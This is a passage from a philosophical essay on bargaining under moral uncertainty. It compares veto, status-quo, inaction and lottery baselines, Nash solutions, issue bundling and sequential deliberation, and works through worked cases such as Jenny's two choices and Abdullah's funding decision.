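More generally, Wentworth and Lorell argue that a committee has a reason to sign such a contract whenever it prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Once it has removed every such case, it acts as if it were maximising a single utility function, and its choices no longer depend on what it already has.

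In this example, the argument works before the offers arrive, while Wentworth and Lorell still have the cheese pizza that neither wants. Once they have a pizza that one of them wants to keep, the contract no longer benefits both. If they already have anchovy, Lorell can only lose by giving up his veto, because he prefers anchovy to pepperoni and can wait for sausage either way. If they already have mushroom, Wentworth can only lose by allowing a move to anchovy. Buchanan and Tullock's constitution has the same limitation, since people are most willing to give up a veto when they don't know whether they will need it.

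Choosing a contract also requires a baseline. Wentworth and Lorell note that even when contracts are possible, the members must bargain over which one to sign, and if they fail to agree, they keep their vetoes. Under the Nash solution with equal weights and the vetoed outcome as the disagreement point, Lorell gives up his veto with a probability of about 0.79 instead of two thirds. Lorell then gains 0.035 and Wentworth gains 0.070. Contracts can only recover gains that both people want. If mushroom and anchovy were the only toppings, every change from one to the other would hurt either Wentworth or Lorell.

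Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses themselves. Their subagents plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd unless a designer or evolution has set the terms for them. Subagents who did plan ahead might accept a mushroom pizza in the hope of finding a vegetarian who would swap it for sausage. The value of each pizza would then change as time ran out or as the subagents learned more about the offers, so the contract would have to cover a whole policy. Two people with different beliefs about the offers might also find no probabilities that suit them both, though they might be able to bet with each other instead.

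Another difficulty is that someone could earn a fee by arranging these contracts for deadlocked groups, which Wentworth and Lorell treat as a business opportunity. If few people have taken it, a likely reason is that designing the contracts and explaining them to everyone costs more than it brings in. Costs of this kind led Buchanan and Tullock away from unanimity.

### Bundling several issues

A more familiar way to find gains is to negotiate about several things at once. Another comment on John's post recommends a single bargain over all of people's values. If one person cares mainly about wild animal suffering and another about creating as much pleasure as possible, each can concede on the issue the other cares about.

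Suppose there are two issues, each on a line from 0 to 1, and the status quo is ½ on both. Party 1 wants 0 on both issues and cares three times as much about the first. Party 2 wants 1 on both and cares three times as much about the second. If y₁ and y₂ are the outcomes, the utilities are

u₁ = 3(1 − y₁) + (1 − y₂)

u₂ = y₁ + 3y₂

If the parties bargain over each issue separately, they deadlock on both, and each stays at a utility of 2. If party 1 gets its way on the first issue and party 2 on the second, each gets 3. This is the Nash solution with equal weights.

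With credences of 0.9 and 0.1 as exponents, the solution from the status quo is (3.2, 2.4). From the worst-case point, (0, 0), it would be (3.6, 1.2). Bundling has ended the deadlock, but the less probable theory still gets twice as much as it would without the favourable status quo. Bundling works only if the theories have different priorities. If both cared three times as much about the first issue as about the second, no exchange could benefit them both, and the status quo would remain on each issue.

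### Letting the baseline expire

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed in 1896 that public spending should need near-unanimous approval. On Rae's reading, Wicksell's system requires unanimity to continue spending as well as to increase it. Old programmes then have no advantage over new ones, because the baseline for both is to spend nothing.

But when a programme expires by default, anyone who wants it to end has the veto. If one party's ideal is to spend nothing, the deadlock theorem applies with x = 0, and the group spends nothing. Rae mentions the Indiana congressman Earl Landgrebe, who claimed to have voted against every nonmilitary appropriation in the 92nd Congress. Under a strict version of Wicksell's rule, he could have blocked all of them by himself.

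Rae finds a similar idea in John C. Calhoun, the American politician who defended South Carolina against a federal tariff in 1828. A veto over new laws would have been little use to Calhoun, since the tariff already existed. Rae therefore reads his theory as giving each major interest a veto over existing policies too. This stops a majority from entrenching a law, but it also lets a minority keep any law from being passed.

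An expiry date works better if nobody wants the programme to lapse, because each party then has a reason to agree. The lapse could also be partial. Return to two parties at opposite ends of a line, and let each party's utility be 1 minus its distance from its ideal, so that the two utilities always add up to 1. Suppose that if they fail to agree, each loses a fifth of its current utility. By the formula for dividing a fixed total, the agreement gives party i

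new uᵢ = 0.8 × old uᵢ + 0.2 × pᵢ

A party with 10% of the weight that starts with a utility of 0.5 gets 0.42 from the first bargain, 0.356 from the second and about 0.14 from the tenth. Its utility would approach 0.1, which equals its weight, from any starting point. The initial state therefore affects the outcome only temporarily, and no party suffers a sudden loss.

This calculation assumes that the parties treat each bargain separately. If they looked ahead, the party that was losing ground would resist earlier. The penalty also has to be believable, though nobody wants to carry it out. A legislature can make it believable more easily than one person's moral theories can, because a legislature can write a cut into law.

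### Bargaining in random pairs

Fain and colleagues avoid general deadlock by requiring only two people to agree at a time. In their method, sequential deliberation, the first randomly chosen pair bargains with some participant's ideal as the disagreement outcome. Each pair's agreement becomes the disagreement outcome for the next random pair, and the last pair's agreement is the final decision.

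Suppose 90% of people want 0 and 10% want 1. If the two people in a pair want different things, they are in deadlock and the previous result stands. If both want 0, they choose 0, and if both want 1, they choose 1. A pair agrees with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. So even if the process started from a status quo of ½, the chance that it would still be there after three rounds is below 1%. In the long run, the probability of ending at 1 is

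0.1² / (0.1² + 0.9²) = 0.012

The table compares this with other ways of deciding. The last column shows each method's average distance from people's ideals, divided by the lowest average any outcome could achieve.

| Method | Outcome | Average distance from ideals | Ratio to the lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone bargains from ½ | ½ | 0.50 | 5 |
| A random dictator decides | 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
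| Random pairs, many rounds | 1 with probability 0.012, otherwise 0 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Majority rule | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |

Fain and colleagues prove that the ratio for random pairs approaches a limit of at most 1.208 on a large family of spaces that includes lines, trees and grids. The worst case occurs when about 29% of people disagree with the rest. After nine rounds, which involve at most 20 people, the bound is below 1.22 regardless of the population's size or the starting point. The worst-case ratio is at least 2 for any method that always picks some person's ideal, and at least 1.316 if the process starts from someone's ideal and stops after one pair has bargained.

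On the same spaces, the final result is Pareto efficient, and people have no reason to misreport their ideals if they expect others to be honest. The guarantees are weaker on other spaces. If distances can follow any pattern, the ratio can reach 3. If a budget is divided among projects and each person wants to fund only one, the ratio is at most 4/3.

An agent could apply the method to moral theories by drawing each pair with probabilities equal to its credences. The efficiency bound would mean little, because it adds up distances for different people and theories may have no common scale, but the procedure itself doesn't need one. The method gives improbable theories little protection. In this example, a theory with 10% credence has a 1.2% chance of prevailing, and one with 1% credence has a chance of about 0.01%. The method can move away from the status quo because two like-minded parties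 can overrule everyone else, so it mostly removes the veto instead of making it harmless.

### When doing nothing entrenches too

The inaction baseline causes the same lock-in as the status-quo baseline whenever the current state continues by itself, as a law or a standing order to a charity does. Those who favor the law or the donation can then block any change under either baseline.

If the current state needs upkeep, an inaction baseline favours different people than a status-quo baseline does. Suppose a coastal town must repair its sea wall every year. Residents near the shore can insist on the repairs if the baseline is the existing policy, but if it is inaction, residents further inland can refuse to pay and let the sea destroy the wall. Ines planned to fell 10 of the 80 hectares of forest over the next ten years. Doing nothing would leave all 80 standing, so the theory that cares only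 about the forest would get its ideal outcome and veto everything else.

The result also depends on whose inaction counts. A factory keeps polluting if the legislature does nothing, but it stops if its owners do nothing. A lottery over the parties' favourite options avoids most of these problems, because past choices affect it only by changing which options remain. Past choices can still hurt a party this way, as when one party has already cut down a forest that its rival most wanted to preserve.

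### How much security is worth

A veto blocks some improvements, but it also protects people from losses that others would impose. Buchanan and Tullock's approach to constitutions suggests how to weigh these two effects. Suppose a group of ten expects many proposals, each of which would give nine members 1 unit and take L units from the tenth. Everyone is equally likely to be the loser each time, and the members can't compensate one another. Each member expects 0.9 − 0.1L from each proposal if a majority decides, and 0 if everyone has a veto, because nothing passes.

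Compared with majority rule, the veto leaves each person 0.7 worse off per proposal when L is 2 and 1.1 better off when L is 20. The two rules are equally good when L is 9. So people who don't know their future position have a reason to want a veto against severe losses but not against minor ones. If they could compensate one another at no cost, a veto would do better than majority rule, since every proposal with L below 9 would pass and the rest would fail.

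This supports much less entrenchment than a status-quo baseline creates. The baseline protects one person's twenty-seventh fur coat as firmly as another person's only one. A floor that covers food, housing and physical safety would give people most of the security they need and leave the rest open to change. The calculation also depends on everyone being equally likely to lose. If the same member loses every time, that member needs the veto most, but the other nine have no selfish reason to grant it.

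Moral theories don't take turns in this way. The agent's credences may stay the same for years, so an improbable theory on which the present is bad can remain in the minority on every decision, and one on which the present is good can block every proposal. The veto also makes it hard for an agent to act on what it learns. Suppose Kira has always ordered the pork pie and then becomes 95% sure that eating pork is wrong. If her usual order is the baseline, the veto would keep her eating the pie. Some delay might be wise, since a clever argument can seem convincing for a week and then turn out to be flawed. A baseline that partly expires each month would give her time to reconsider and let her change what she eats if she still believed the argument at the end of the year.

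## When the same decision is described differently

The theory that keeps Kira eating pork might trade its veto for something it values more, such as a say in how she spends her holidays, but only if she treats her diet and her holidays as a single decision. The result can also depend on whether she lists a dish that nobody would order, or counts two nearly identical theories as one. None of this changes what she can do or how her theories evaluate it, so ideally it would not change the advice she gets.

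### Options that nobody would choose

One of Nash's conditions is that removing an option the rule did not choose leaves the choice unchanged. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat this as open to dispute, citing Luce and Raiffa's suggestion that a bargainer whose best available outcome improves may reasonably aspire to more. But they find a weaker condition compelling, that an extra option should make no difference if it leaves the Pareto frontier unchanged. The rat experiments that Abdullah was asked to fund leave the frontier unchanged.

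Both conditions hold the disagreement point fixed, so they don't apply if the extra option moves it. The table shows what Abdullah funds if he has equal credence in both views and funding nothing is worth 0 on each. The last column replaces the rat experiments with the project to block food aid, which is worth (20.1, −10).

| Baseline | Three serious applications | With the rat experiments | With the food-aid project |
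|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Disease project | Disease project | Disease project |
| Random dictator | 78% disease project, 22% leaflets | 78% disease project, 22% leaflets | About 50% each |
| Worst-case point, frontier only | Disease project | Disease project | 44% disease project, 56% leaflets |
| Worst-case point, all options | Disease project | Cash transfers | 44% disease project, 56% leaflets |

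Unlike the rat experiments, the food-aid project changes the lottery, because one theory ranks it first. It also extends the Pareto frontier, so computing the worst-case point from the frontier no longer helps. Using the frontier excludes options that are bad for every theory, but not options that are excellent for one theory and terrible for another.

The food-aid project lowers the humans-only theory's fallback by 5 under the lottery and by 10 under the worst-case point. The drop is smaller under the lottery because the damage is multiplied by the credence in the theory that wants the project, which is one half here. If that credence were 1%, the fallback would fall by only 0.1 under the lottery but still by 10 under the worst-case point.

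The worst-case point can also move when an applicant withdraws. If the leaflet charity drops out, the point computed from the frontier rises from (10, 0) to (10, 9). Abdullah then goes from funding the disease project outright to tossing a fair coin between it and the cash transfers, although the leaflets were never going to get any money. With inaction or the status quo as the baseline, the disagreement point doesn't depend on the menu, so both have the advantage of satisfying Nash's condition in full.

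### Splitting a theory

Splitting a theory into identical copies changes the bargain if all theories have equal exponents, but not if the exponents are the credences in the theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues use equal exponents and consider the choice unimportant for their purposes.

It matters in Jane's case if she has 60% credence in total utilitarianism and 40% in anti-natalism. With equal exponents, about 12% of her money goes to fertility and the rest to bed nets. Now suppose she counts total utilitarianism as two copies with 30% credence each. Both copies would spend their own shares on fertility, so the fallback is still (2, −2). But the product now contains total utilitarianism's gain twice. If f is the fraction that goes to fertility, it is

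(1 + 7f)² × (5 − 13f)

which is largest when f is about 0.21. Ten copies would raise f to 0.34, and the limit is 0.38, where anti-natalism has nothing left to gain. With her credences as exponents, fertility gets 17% however many copies she counts. Plant lists robustness to how theories are divided among the advantages of internal bargaining. That is true of each theory's share of the resources, but it is true of the deal they strike only if credences are the exponents.

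When a theory is subdivided in practice, the resulting versions usually differ a little, and the status quo is then a bad baseline. Suppose someone gives a tenth of her income to charity and is considering a fifth. Both of her theories favour the increase. She then realises that one of them has two versions, and that the less plausible one, in which she has 1% credence, slightly favours a tenth. Under the status quo baseline, that version vetoes the increase. Under the lottery, she gives a fifth with 99% probability. Every distinction she draws between theories adds a potential veto under the status quo, whereas the lottery limits a new version's influence to its credence.

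The lottery has a weakness of its own: when a theory is almost indifferent between two options, a change in its ranking that hardly matters to it can greatly improve another theory's fallback. Suppose theory 1 values a at 1 and b at 0.99, while theory 2 values a at 0, b at 0.6 and its own favourite at 1. With equal credences, theory 2's fallback is 0.5. If half the credence in theory 1 moves to a version that ranks b just above a, theory 2's fallback rises to 0.65.

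### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the case of Jenny to raise a more serious problem. Jenny faces two unrelated choices: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one, and much more strongly favours giving the money to reduce extinction risk. The common-sense theory slightly favours supporting homeless people, and much more strongly favours not killing anyone. The table gives the value of each combination under both theories, with total utilitarianism first.

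| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny makes the choices separately, the theories disagree over two options each time and there is nothing to trade, so she tosses a fair coin for each choice. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected value for each theory is 0. If she makes the choices together, the best outcome is (10, −10) under total utilitarianism and (−10, 10) under the common-sense theory, so the random-dictator point is (0, 0). Bargaining from there leads to (9, 9), where each issue is settled in favour of the theory that gives it more weight. Bargaining from the worst-case point, (−10, −10), leads to the same result.

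The lottery is worth (0, 0) to the theories whether Jenny makes her choices separately or together. When each theory's utilities for separate issues add up, its favourite combination consists of its favourite option on each issue, so its expected value from one lottery over combinations equals the sum of its expected values from separate lotteries. The same is true of inaction and the status quo, provided that their effects on the two issues also add up. Combining the choices therefore leaves the baseline unchanged, but it changes the bargain because the product of the two theories' total gains is not the sum of the products for each issue.

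How much the grouping matters still depends on the baseline. If Jenny's current practice is the common-sense theory's favourite, (−10, 10), that theory blocks every change whether she takes the choices together or separately. The answer is stable, but only because the status quo is already the best outcome for one theory. Bundling ended the deadlock in the earlier two-issue case because the status quo there was halfway between the parties on both issues.

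If her current practice is (−9, −9), taking the two choices separately rather than together makes a bigger difference than it does with the lottery. The theories deadlock on each separate choice, because one favors what she now does about the killing and the other favors what she now does with the money. She would therefore keep choosing the combination worth −9 to each theory, even though taking the choices together would give each theory 9.

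If the baseline is instead doing nothing, the two people die when bargaining fails, so the common-sense theory can veto the killing in either version. Suppose leaving the money unspent is half a unit worse for each theory than the donation it likes less. The Nash solution then gives the money to reducing extinction risk with a probability of about 74%, whether or not Jenny combines the choices. The answers agree only because inaction already settles whether to kill.

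The case also works with unequal credences. When Jenny combines the choices and bargains from the lottery, she picks the (9, 9) compromise for certain as long as each theory has at least about 20% credence. If she bargains from the worst-case point, 5% is enough. But if she takes the choices separately, a theory with 20% credence has only a 20% chance of winning on the issue where its stakes are highest.

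Replacing the coin tosses with a definite act doesn't solve the problem. Under Kaczmarek and colleagues' alternative rule, Jenny takes the option most likely to be drawn, and if options tie, she may take any of them. Each choice is a tie when taken separately, so she may kill one person and support homeless people, a combination worth −9 to both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues accept that all four combinations would be permissible on this description.

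### A common scale

Maximising expected choiceworthiness handles all of these cases well if the theories share a fixed scale. Suppose the numbers in Jenny's table are on such a scale. Letting the two die is then 1 worse according to total utilitarianism and 19 better according to common sense, while giving to extinction risk is 19 better according to total utilitarianism and 1 worse according to common sense. With equal credences, Jenny reaches (9, 9) by deciding each issue alone. If the issues are separable on every theory, the weighted sum over both is the sum of the weighted sums for each, so the grouping can't matter. Adding options doesn't change the scores of the others, and splitting a theory splits its credence without changing the total.

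All of this depends on the fixed scale, whose absence was a main reason for bargaining. An agent without one can construct a substitute by normalising the theories' utilities, which means stretching or shrinking them until each theory has the same spread, for example the same distance between best and worst. But normalising brings back the sensitivity to description.

In Abdullah's case, normalising by the range of the available options favours the disease project among the three serious applications. Adding the rat experiments widens the range on the all-animals view from 10 to 70, so that view's preferences among the other projects count for less, and the cash transfers win. Bargaining from the worst-case point over all options produces the same switch. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that normalising over the Pareto frontier prevents it, so the two methods do about equally well on this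 test. But the food-aid project lies on the frontier, and adding it makes the leaflets win.

Normalisation also fails in Jenny's case. If she rescales the theories separately for each choice, every choice has equal stakes under both theories. With 51% credence in total utilitarianism, she follows it both times and ends up at (10, −10). If she rescales once for all four combinations, she chooses (9, 9). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt write that the problem of small worlds has no direct analogue for maximising expected choiceworthiness, but this is true only if the scale stays the same from one decision to the next.

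Normalising each decision separately can lead to a series of choices that is worse for every theory than an available alternative. Suppose an agent divides her credence equally among three theories and faces three yes-or-no questions. Each theory gains 10 from a yes on its own question and loses 1 from a yes on each of the others. If each question is normalised separately, two theories oppose each yes and one supports it, all with equal force, so the answer is no every time. Three yeses would have been better by 8 for every theory. A separate lottery on each question would give each theory an expected gain of about 2.7 over three noes.

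Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that following the most probable theory can likewise lead to a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the agent has any credence in. Gustafsson thinks the problem extends to other methods that avoid comparing value across theories, including normalised ones. Jenny's coin tosses have the same defect, since (9, 9) is better according to both theories. The small-world problem is therefore a strong objection to bargaining issue by issue, but a weak reason to replace bargaining with another method that has no common scale.

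Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's second objection concerns risk. In one of their examples, an act is worth (2, 1) in one of two equally likely states and (1, 2) in the other. A rival act is worth (2, 1) in both. With equal credences and a baseline of (0, 0), the Nash product favours the first act, which has expected gains of 1.5 and 1.5. But once the agent learns which state is actual, each act gives gains of 2 and 1 in some order, so their products are equal. She therefore prefers the first act before she learns the state, even though she would have no reason to prefer it in either state. Maximising expected choiceworthiness ranks the acts equally both before and after she learns the state, if the utilities share a scale. This objection applies to the Nash product even when the agent considers all her decisions together.

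These two complaints explain why Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred maximising expected choiceworthiness in their 2019 draft. In the 2024 version, published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, they call it an open question whether bargaining or maximising expected choiceworthiness with a normalised scale is better. The later verdict seems right for that comparison, because normalisation has its own small-world problem. But an agent who believes that the theories really share a scale has much less reason to bargain.

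### Bargaining over everything at once

The most direct reply is that Jenny should make one bargain over all her choices. No theory would then waste influence on issues where it has little at stake, and there would be only one correct grouping. But a complete plan has to cover every situation she might face for the rest of her life, and thirty yes-or-no choices alone allow more than a billion combinations. The result would also depend on guesses about which choices will come up, since a theory would save its concessions for an important issue expected next year.

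Such a bargain must also be binding. Suppose Jenny lets the two people die, as agreed, and then treats the donation as a new decision. If she decides it by coin toss, the overall result is worth −0.5 on total utilitarianism and 9.5 on the common-sense theory. A bargainer for total utilitarianism who foresaw this would not agree to concede first. But if Jenny keeps to the plan whatever happens, her later choices reflect the credences she had when she made it, even if she has since changed her mind about morality.

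Plant answers that this shows that decisions are complicated and is no objection in principle to bargaining, since even people who are certain about morality find it hard to plan their lives. This is true, but it doesn't answer the whole objection. A convinced utilitarian who thinks about one decision at a time will usually come close to what a full plan would recommend, whereas Jenny can think clearly about each choice and still end up with a result that is much worse, by the standards of both her theories, than the one they would have agreed on.

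Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a rule for how much to include, called decisionism. Under this rule, an agent's options are the plans she can decide on now. Nobody can decide on a plan for a whole lifetime, but Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should let the two die and give the money to extinction risk. This works well when she knows about both choices from the start. If the second arises unexpectedly a week after the first, she could not have included it, and each choice gets its own coin toss. Decisionism makes the grouping less arbitrary, but the advice still depends on the order in which news arrives and how much the agent can keep in mind.

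A rough estimate of the grand bargain can do much of the work. If gᵢ is party i's gain over the baseline in the full Nash solution, that solution also maximises the weighted sum

Σᵢ (pᵢ/gᵢ) uᵢ

A weighted sum can be split by issue, so an agent who knows the weights can apply them to one decision at a time. In Jenny's case, both theories have a credence of 0.5 and a gain of 9, so their weights are equal. With equal weights, she should let the two die and give the money to extinction risk, even if she considers each choice alone. She doesn't need to estimate the weights accurately, because any ratio between 1 to 19 and 19 to 1 gives the same answers. When the full solution is a lottery, the options in it tie under the weights, so she needs the full calculation to get the probabilities.

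The baseline affects this approximation by changing each theory's gain. With the lottery as the baseline, neither theory's gain is close to zero in Jenny's case, so moderate errors are harmless. If the baseline is a status quo at (−10, 10), the common-sense theory gains nothing from the bargain and its weight becomes infinite. Total utilitarianism then has no influence on any later choice on which the two disagree.
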